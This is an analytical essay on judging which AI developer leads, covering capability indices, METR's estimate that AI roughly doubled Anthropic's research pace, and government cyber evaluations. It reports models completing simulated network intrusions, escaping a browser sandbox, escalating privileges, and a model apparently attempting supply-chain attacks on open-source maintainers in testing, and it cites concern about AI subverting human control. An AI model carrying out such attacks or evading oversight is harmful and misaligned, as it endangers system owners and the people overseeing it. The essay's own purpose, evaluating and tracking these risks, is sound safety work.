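Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general one. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few components explained much of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the 2023 results partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble a set that covered most of human intelligence, and an AI system may need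 a different set. If the tests are too narrow, the analysis will miss the abilities they don't measure.

Even a strong general factor needs careful interpretation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to having many of them, so a model that does well at everything isn't by itself evidence of a single underlying ability. Krakauer's analysis covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks and treats time as a separate dimension.

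Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

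The difference matters a lot for judging safety. In the deep world, the developer with the highest general score probably also leads in dangerous capabilities. In the contingent world, a capability improves with the rest only if someone has a reason to train it. Developers have strong reasons to train models for AI research, and could do so without improving much else. Few customers ask for help with biological weapons, so the general score could overstate or understate a model's capability in that area.

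### Two models that both score 160

Suppose A's and B's best models each have an ECI of 160, so neither has a general lead. Both models take a hacking test with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1. The formula predicts 50 percent for each, but A's model scores 65 percent and B's scores 35 percent.

Solving the formula for the capability that matches each result gives the difficulty plus ln(score / (1 − score)) / *α*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For A, ln(0.65/0.35) is 0.62, and dividing by 0.1 gives 6.2. A's model therefore performs on this test like one with an ECI of 166.2, and B's like one with an ECI of 153.8. The two models have the same general score, but on this test they perform like models 12.4 ECI points apart, or about ten and a half months at 14 points a year.

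Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a more careful version of this calculation. It keeps each test's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the tests in one domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but worse than expected of such a model on other tests.

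The answer depends heavily on the slope. With the same 65 and 35 percent, the gap could be any of these:

| Slope of the test | Gap in points | Gap at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24.8 | 21 months |
| 0.1 | 12.4 | 10.6 months |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 months |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 months |

A curve drawn through the two FrontierMath results given earlier would have a slope of about 0.3. Two results are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that 0.1 is not a safe assumption. Anyone converting a difference in test scores into months has to look up the slope for that test.

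The pace is also uncertain. Epoch AI scales all its domain scores to rise at the same overall rate as the general index, so the figure of 14 points a year doesn't separately measure how fast hacking ability is improving. If models have recently been improving much faster at hacking than at other things, B could close the gap sooner than the table implies.

Under the same formula, small departures from the predicted scores can produce the situation in which A was six months ahead overall and B was level in AI research. At 14 points a year, six months is 7 points, so suppose A is at 160 and B is at 153. On an AI research test with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts 50 percent for A and 33 percent for B. If both score 41 percent, A has lost its lead in this domain by doing nine percentage points worse than predicted while B did eight points better.

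Misses of eight or nine percentage points are probably common. If models' scores on a typical benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, predictions from a general score that accounts for 71 percent of the variation will typically be off by about 13 points. At 81 percent, they will be off by about 11. The standard deviation of 25 points is an assumption, but it would have to be much smaller for misses of eight or nine points to be unusual.

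### Where a general score fails

Developers can train models specifically to do well on the tests. Epoch AI notes some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. If so, those models are less capable than their index scores suggest, and they trail the leading closed models by more than the index shows. For biological weapons, this error would make the warning time look shorter than it is.

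Specialised models cause the opposite error. A model can excel in one field but have a low ECI, or have none because it has results on fewer than four of the tests. The genome-design systems used in the virus work are an extreme case.

Tests also stop being informative once models score at or near the maximum. By mid-November 2026, the best score was 100 percent on both the mock mathematics contest and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A perfect score shows only that a model is above the level of the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score was 97 percent. With a slope of 0.1, going from 50 to 51 percent corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, but going from 97 to 98 percent corresponds to 4.2 points, or more than three months. A couple of badly written questions could create or erase a lead of that size.

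Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The first developer to do well on one could therefore get too much credit until more results arrive.

The general index's most serious gap for a safety judgement is in the subjects it covers. Epoch AI says that the index contains "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", and it had to add 34 of them to produce a separate cyber score. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general one, so a judge who relied on the general index would have had no score for it. To find out whether Mythos Preview was a real jump in hacking ability, Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber tests and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a security flaw. Epoch AI's domain scores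 cover only cyber, software engineering and mathematics, so a judge has to look elsewhere for biology, persuasion and safety research.

Adding more dangerous-capability tests to the general index wouldn't solve this. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, even though the questions would be the same. Adding 34 cyber tests to the existing 41 would make the "general" score depend heavily on hacking ability. A different mix of tests could produce a different leader, and no statistical procedure can determine how much hacking should count compared with chemistry.

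A newer difficulty is that safeguards can distort public scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's filters flagged some of the questions outside evaluators used to test it. Through the interface most of them used, a flagged question produced a refusal, which evaluators could either count as a failure or replace with an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded the older model being used on about 8 percent of the tasks in its index. Outsiders could not independently test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. A public score may therefore fairly measure what customers can buy but understate what the developer has, probably most in the fields that the filters are meant to protect.

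### Are the differences only noise?

A defender of the general score could argue that most of these domain differences are noise. Test results vary with the wording of the question, the software around the model and the computing power it gets. Most of the components that Epoch AI found were no larger than random data would produce. Averaging over many tests cancels out much of this variation, so the average might predict hacking ability better than a single noisy hacking test does.

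This is a good reason not to take the ten and a half months at face value. If half the variation that the general score leaves unexplained were noise, the best guess for the gap between A and B would fall by half, to 6.2 points or about five months, but not to zero. If the hacking test had only 40 questions, chance in the choice of questions would produce a difference of more than 21 percentage points only about one time in twenty, and the difference here was 30. That calculation works only if the judge picked the test in advance, because someone who searches forty benchmarks for the largest gap will find a large one by luck.

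The obvious remedy is a second hacking test with different questions. If A's model is again well ahead, noise is unlikely to explain the lead. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a domain before it publishes a score. That is a sensible minimum, but a judge should want more than two for a decision as serious as a four-month delay.

Some of these differences surely disappear soon, as rivals copy whatever works, but the "Claudiness" pattern lasted through nearly a year of releases. The five models that scored highest on that component came out between June 2024 and May 2025. Even a short-lived difference can matter. If A's advantage in hacking disappears after four months, it has still lasted more than twice as long as Astra's 1.7-month lead on the general index.

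The reply is strongest when the general gap is very large. Suppose B were 21 points, or 18 months, behind A. On the same test as before, A would be predicted to score 50 percent and B 11 percent. For B to be level, both would have to score 26 percent, which is 24 percentage points below A's prediction and 15 above B's. That is unlikely for two general-purpose models, so the general score is enough to rule B out as a close rival, unless B has a specialised or unreleased model. A judge needs the domain results when the gap is 7 points, and when it is 2 points the general score doesn't even establish who is ahead overall.

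A single score can also be enough to raise an alarm, since a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months. When the simulated pace didn't change, the method still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. On real data, it found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just below their detection threshold of 2. Detection within two to three months is soon enough to prompt a developer with a long lead to retest its rivals, but a lead of 1.7 months would be over by then.

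## Measuring a lead in automated AI research

A general capability score can show that a developer has sped up, but only after the developer has built better models. Automated AI research is the most likely cause of a speed-up, so it needs to be measured separately. A lead in automated research also keeps growing until rivals have the same capability.

Suppose A and B both have an ECI of 170. A's AI systems do so much of its research that A gains 28 points a year, while B gains 14. After three months, A is at 177 and B is at 173.5. B will need three more months to reach 177, so A has a three-month lead. If both rates stay the same, A's lead will grow by another month every month.

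A judge comparing the two scores would have called a tie on the first day and might still do so three months later, because the 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 ran about 3.3 points either side of its score. If A's and B's scores have independent errors of that size, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 4.6 points. A needs about four months to open a larger gap, and by then it is four months ahead.

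### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have each defined dangerous automation of AI research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has two tests, and meeting either is enough. One is met if Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means the models could cost up to five times as much as the staff.

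The other test requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall AI capabilities improving twice as fast as it would otherwise expect. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

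Doubling the rate here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first. Anthropic warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input needn't produce twice the progress.

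OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they could do in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, shown either by a research agent that outperforms human scientists or by a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The faster pace would have to last for several months.

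| Test | Condition | What a judge has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | AI could do the research staff's work at up to five times the cost | Ability to do the company's own research |
| Anthropic, speed | Overall progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Pace of general progress, and its cause |
| OpenAI, High | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a good engineer | Uplift per person |
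| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | Ability, or pace of progress |

Which company announces a threshold first doesn't show who is ahead, because companies define their thresholds differently. Suppose company A uses Anthropic's thresholds, company B uses OpenAI's, and automation has doubled the pace of progress at both. A has crossed its threshold. B may have passed OpenAI's High threshold, but it is far from the fivefold speed-up that would count as Critical.

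The speed test also uses the general score. Anthropic refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities", so it is using general performance to detect one specific ability. The test measures how fast the score rises, because automation that really helps should eventually make everything improve faster. The score's level is a poor guide to a lead in AI research, since two developers at 170 may differ greatly in how well they automate it. Measuring the rate of improvement also avoids a problem with research exercises, which a model can do well on without making its developer any faster.

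Measuring the slope has drawbacks. A change in slope takes months to detect, as the example of A and B showed, and it can also come from hiring or extra computing. The slope has the same faults as the index, including its choice of tests and its reliance on problems with answers that are easy to check.

The replacement test alone would come too late, though, because a company could double its research pace without replacing any of its researchers. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

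### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace of AI research and development (R&D) comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

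The blogger thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the information it had access to in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for its internal models, measures of training compute (the computing power used to train models), and records of how efficient its algorithms had become. METR also saw staff surveys, headcounts, code output and spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 key people. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

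METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

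That range is wider than the confidence interval because statistical error is only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate moved between 1.1 and 2.9 as METR changed its analysis method. In the example of A and B, a speed-up of 1.3 times would put A about one point ahead after three months, and a speed-up of 3 times would put it seven points ahead. At its own pace, B would need less than a month to make up the smaller gap and six months to make up the larger one.

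Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. As thezvi notes, someone who saw only the public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

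The finding applies to tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. METR is less sure how far the acceleration carries over to broader, vaguer work, which includes choosing which research question to pursue. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of METR's text, lists possible errors. The AECI's focus on checkable tasks could make the acceleration look too large, but the AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects, and some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

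The baseline may also be too low, which would matter more for the threshold. METR has reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 20 percent higher, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Anthropic's speed test is meant to guard against this by requiring a comparison with the fastest sustained progress, but someone still has to decide which period that was.

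### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this guess very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

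Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by working with people, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

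So the replacement test seems not to have been met, while the speed test is close to being met. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, but the interval includes 2, and Anthropic's wording covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Automation need only be a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thought the threshold had already been crossed, and Anthropic declared later in November that it had been.

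Anthropic's models may have passed the company's early-warning threshold months earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already done so, though it agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. An error of several months in dating a threshold is as large as most leads, so it could change a judgement about who is ahead.

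Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. It also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication would not have settled every dispute.

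McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is fair from a safety point of view, but it makes a lead harder to judge, because stronger evidence that a company has found a faster way to do research gives the company more reason to hide that evidence.

There is some reason to trust METR's conclusion anyway. METR expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to make a large acceleration unlikely, and according to thezvi its team had not expected to find one. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their minds after seeing private data are more convincing than people who find what they expected, but publishing the data would be stronger evidence.

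### Asking researchers how much AI helps

An easier approach is to ask researchers how much more they get done with AI. Their answers are much higher than METR's estimate of the company's pace. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

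METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered them with little effort, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait two days for an experiment to finish.

Diminishing returns could reconcile a 12-fold uplift in researchers' output with a doubled pace of progress. If the pace is proportional to output raised to some power *k*, then *k* must be about 0.28 for 12 times the output to produce twice the pace. Alternatively, researchers may be overestimating their uplift. If it is really 4 times, *k* is 0.5. The polls don't show which explanation is right, but if better AI assistance doubled output again, progress would speed up by about 21 percent under the first explanation and 41 percent under the second.

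More careful surveys find smaller numbers. Respondents in a survey by METR (2026) reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure, and their speed by 3. Speed probably rises more than value because people also use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing by hand. On a question worded the same way for each date, respondents put the multiplier for value at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects that they were thinking of its past findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

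Anthropic's more formal survey, in March 2026, had 130 participants and a median answer of 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing problems with the sample and with the wording and coarseness of the questions.

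A controlled trial should be more accurate than a survey, but researchers have become reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026) ran a trial in which developers proposed tasks, some of which they would then have to do without AI tools. One developer admitted to leaving out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. A trial without such tasks will understate how much AI helps, and the problem will grow as the tools improve. Randomly giving some teams last year's model instead of no model might reduce the problem, because fewer people would mind.

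Code output is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled the typical researcher's output, though this is a personal view that some colleagues reject.

In a simple model, an eightfold increase in code might lead to a much smaller increase in research. If coding accounts for a third of the value of research, and everything else stays the same, output doubles (the cube root of eight is two). If coding accounts for half, output rises by a factor of 2.8. These figures depend on each line of new code being as useful as a line of old code. Kwa makes a similar assumption, and it is doubtful. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real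 gain, and that Claude's code was somewhat worse than code written by Anthropic's employees in late 2025.

Uplift surveys don't help much in comparing two companies. Company A's employees might report a 12-fold uplift and company B's a 4-fold uplift because A has better AI, or because A asked on Slack and B used a careful questionnaire. The surveys are more useful for following one company over time, if it keeps asking the same people the same question.

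### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's intern

A company can measure how much of the work AI leads, instead of how much faster people work. Anthropic did this in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. On its R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an outsider would want to see people rate a sample of it too.

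The rise is steep, but the index doesn't measure speed. If the 26 percent is a share of working time and people no longer need to spend any time on it, they could do the remaining 74 percent about 1.35 times as fast. That is well short of a doubling, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI helping mostly as an assistant. Two companies could also both score 26 percent while one got far more AI assistance with the other three-quarters of the work.

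Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research will be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. He may be right, but the last few tasks to automate are often the hardest, and a short series of ratings can't show whether they will be here.

OpenAI uses another measure. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to step in.

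The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its general scores kept rising. If he is right, OpenAI's general progress was not bringing a matching improvement in the research ability that matters most here. But the results may be flat because the tasks depend on some skill that hasn't improved, or the company may have gained a lot from AI assistance that tests of independent work don't capture.

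METR's and Naam's readings measure different things, so together they don't show that Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled by looking at how fast general scores were rising, with unreleased models included. Naam's reading that OpenAI's research results are flat comes from its models' performance on particular tasks. OpenAI's general progress might also have doubled, and Anthropic's models might also have flat results on OpenAI's tasks.

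### From one company's pace to a lead

METR studied only Anthropic. The findings are good evidence that Anthropic has accelerated, and fairly good evidence that AI is the main reason. Showing that Anthropic has a lead would also require knowing the pace of its nearest rival.

In this example, A is seven points ahead and now gains 28 points a year, double its old pace. For four possible speeds for B, the table shows A's lead in months, which is the time B would need to reach A's position at that moment.

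| B's pace, in points a year | A's lead today | A's lead after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 points, or 6 months | 14 points, or 12 months |
| 21 | 7 points, or 4 months | 10.5 points, or 6 months |
| 28 | 7 points, or 3 months | 7 points, or 3 months |
| 35 | 7 points, or 2.4 months | 3.5 points, or 1.2 months |

A study of A alone would produce the same result in all four rows. In the first row, A could delay for four months today and stay ahead. In the third row, both companies have doubled their pace, and the same delay would let B overtake A. News that A has sped up could therefore easily come while its lead in months is shrinking.

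According to Bot Mutiny, METR made one calculation that included other developers, and the acceleration was only 1.4 times when it used models from all of them. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's rivals have sped up less, because the pool still includes Anthropic and METR did not have the same access to anyone else's unreleased models. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either could explain the difference even if rivals have sped up just as much.

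Unequal access to companies' internal models can make one company appear ahead of another when they are level. Suppose companies A and B are identical, both gain 28 points a year, and both release each model three months after training it. An evaluator with internal access only to A would compare A's internal model with B's public one and find a gap of seven points. Converting that gap to time at the old pace of 14 points a year would make A appear six months ahead.

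B can also buy access to A's public models and use them to speed up its own research. Part of A's advantage in automation therefore lasts only until release, and the rest comes from unreleased models, internal tools and the computing power to run many agents at once. Peter Wildeford, also quoted by thezvi, stresses that AI companies can do far more with the same model than their customers can, because they run it on much more computing power. A may preserve more of its research lead by delaying a release while still using the model internally.

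### What a comparison would need

To judge a lead in automated research, an evaluator would need the same evidence from both companies:

- Scores for each company's best internal models, on one index and the same tests, dated by when training finished and not by when the public got access.
- The pace of improvement over the same months, measured against the same baseline period, with a range for the difference between the two companies.
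- Growth in computing power and research staff, so that the evaluator can separate the effect of AI from the effect of spending more.
- Results on a shared set of unpublished research tasks, including some vague ones, with equal computing budgets and a record of every human intervention. A second run with each company's usual budget would show what it can do in practice.
- Uplift surveys with the same questions, sent in the same week to people in similar jobs.

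Those are measures of ability and speed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes others that would show how far automation has gone in practice, such as how researchers divide their time and what share of a company's research spending goes on capital, like computing, instead of labour. If A's researchers spend most of their week reviewing the work of AI systems and B's spend it writing code, the companies are probably at different stages, whatever their scores are. The paper also discusses whether automation speeds up safety work as much as capability work, and whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates. A faster company that can no longer check its own research may not be able to use its lead safely. The paper recommends tracking incidents in which AI systems subvert human control.

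Anthropic already had most of the items in the list, since METR saw versions of them. The main difficulty is getting them from two competitors at once. A single evaluator working inside both companies could compare the evidence privately and publish only the result, for example that A is one to five months ahead. This would address McCandlish's worry about a roadmap, because neither company would learn how the other does its research.

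A company that learns it is one month ahead may still cut corners, as the leader does in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The evaluator could share the range with both boards and a regulator without making it public, but outsiders would then have to trust the evaluator even more than they have to trust METR now.

Until someone makes such a comparison, A's board should plan for the third row of the table, in which B has accelerated as much as A has. Both companies employ similar people, buy similar hardware and have strong reasons to automate their research. A needs evidence about B before it relies on a longer lead.

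## Measuring a lead in cyber capability and autonomy

Evidence about rivals is easier to get for cyber capability because two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models from several developers on the same tasks. Some of these tests also measure autonomy, because the model has to complete the many steps of a serious attack without help.

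### Harm, theft and defence

Someone with B's model could launch cyberattacks on hospitals, banks or power grids, and A's safety work on its own model wouldn't stop them. A lead helps here only if A gets the capability first and uses the time to warn the likely victims and equip them to defend themselves.

If B steals the weights of A's best model, A could suddenly lose its six-month lead in everything that model can do, though it would keep its staff and methods. The weights are a very large file of numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training.

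B can manage this without being better at hacking than A, as long as it can get past A's defences. A judge should therefore compare B's cyber skill with A's security as well as with A's cyber skill. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model) among the company's protections. The longer A delays, the longer such protections have to hold. To use an invented figure, a 5 percent chance of theft each month would give A about a 19 percent chance of losing its lead during a four-month delay.

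The same skill also helps defenders, who can find flaws and fix them before an attacker does. While testing Astra, OpenAI saw it discover and use two unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and began reporting them to V8's maintainers. A cyber lead therefore gives A both a warning and help in building the defence, provided that the owners of vulnerable systems install the fixes in time. A lead in biological weapons also gives A a warning, but A's model does little to build the defence.

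### Two kinds of test

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute measures cyber skill with narrow tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the model's cyber time horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

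Each model can use at most 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per task. The cap makes models of different ages comparable. But recent models gain the most from more tokens, so the cap probably makes their advantage over older models look too small.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, and the new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. If A's horizon is twice B's, A is one doubling ahead, which is eight months on the older estimate and 4.7 months on the newer one. After a four-month delay, A would have four months of its lead left on the older estimate and about three weeks on the newer one.

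Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by so much that the narrow tasks can no longer rank them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. These results would look the same even if one model were far ahead of the other on harder tasks.

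To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks with security flaws to exploit. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and can use up to 100 million tokens. There are no defenders, and setting off an alert has no consequences.

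The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, and AISI reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The later checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

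### What ten attempts can show

The later checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, but the 95 percent range for the true success rate runs from about 26 to 88 percent for the checkpoint and from about 7 to 65 percent for GPT-5.5. Two models that both had a true rate of 45 percent would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each model to distinguish a 30 percent success rate from a 60 percent one fairly reliably.

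More attempts would show only which model is better at attacking this particular network. Comparing their hacking ability more broadly requires other tests, and the results of those tests differ. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports both models' results on two more benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8 and measures how powerful an attack it can build from each. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

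| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", completed attacks | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI's expert-level narrow tasks | 68.6 percent | Slightly higher |
| ExploitBench | 57.2 percent | 40.7 percent |
| CTF-Archive | 65.6 percent | 70.5 percent |

The Decoder notes that the difference on the expert-level tasks is within the margin of error, and the difference on the hacking puzzles is also small enough to be chance. On ExploitBench, the 16.5-point gap is more than ten times its standard error. The evidence therefore supports a lead for Anthropic in building attacks from known flaws, at least in V8, and a tie in the rest. Cyber capability covers several skills, and reporting it as a single result can hide the one clear difference.

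The two versions of Mythos Preview differ from each other as much as the better one differs from GPT-5.5, yet they have the same name. A comparison between companies should therefore give the exact version of each model and the date of the test.

### OpenAI's Critical level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions without a person guiding it:

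- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

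This is good evidence that OpenAI has moved forward, but not that it is ahead, because the comparisons are with its own earlier model. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Anthropic could build a model that is better at hacking than Astra without announcing that it had crossed one. The date of an announcement also depends on when a company tests its model and how much proof it wants. In August, OpenAI could only say that it was unable to rule out the Critical level. The model may have had the capability for weeks by then.

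Companies would also have to agree on what "well-protected" means. The security lab Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI and Irregular used different targets, so their findings can both be right.

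AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, is a useful independent check and is also relevant to theft. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for corporate work, management and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the task as gaining administrative control of the research network. AISI had not planted a route into it. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

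A thief would look for weights in a place like an AI developer's own research network, so this result should worry developers. It doesn't show that a model could steal them. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no security team watching it. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let a model reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The range left out cloud services, which most real companies depend on.

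Zero Energy doesn't establish a lead over rivals either. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. But the three models with reported results all come from OpenAI, and Mythos Preview's known scores are from April and on easier ranges. The results do show that two models that both succeed every time can be compared on speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If A had the newer model and B the older one, A could attack almost three times as fast.

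### How far behind are open-weight models?

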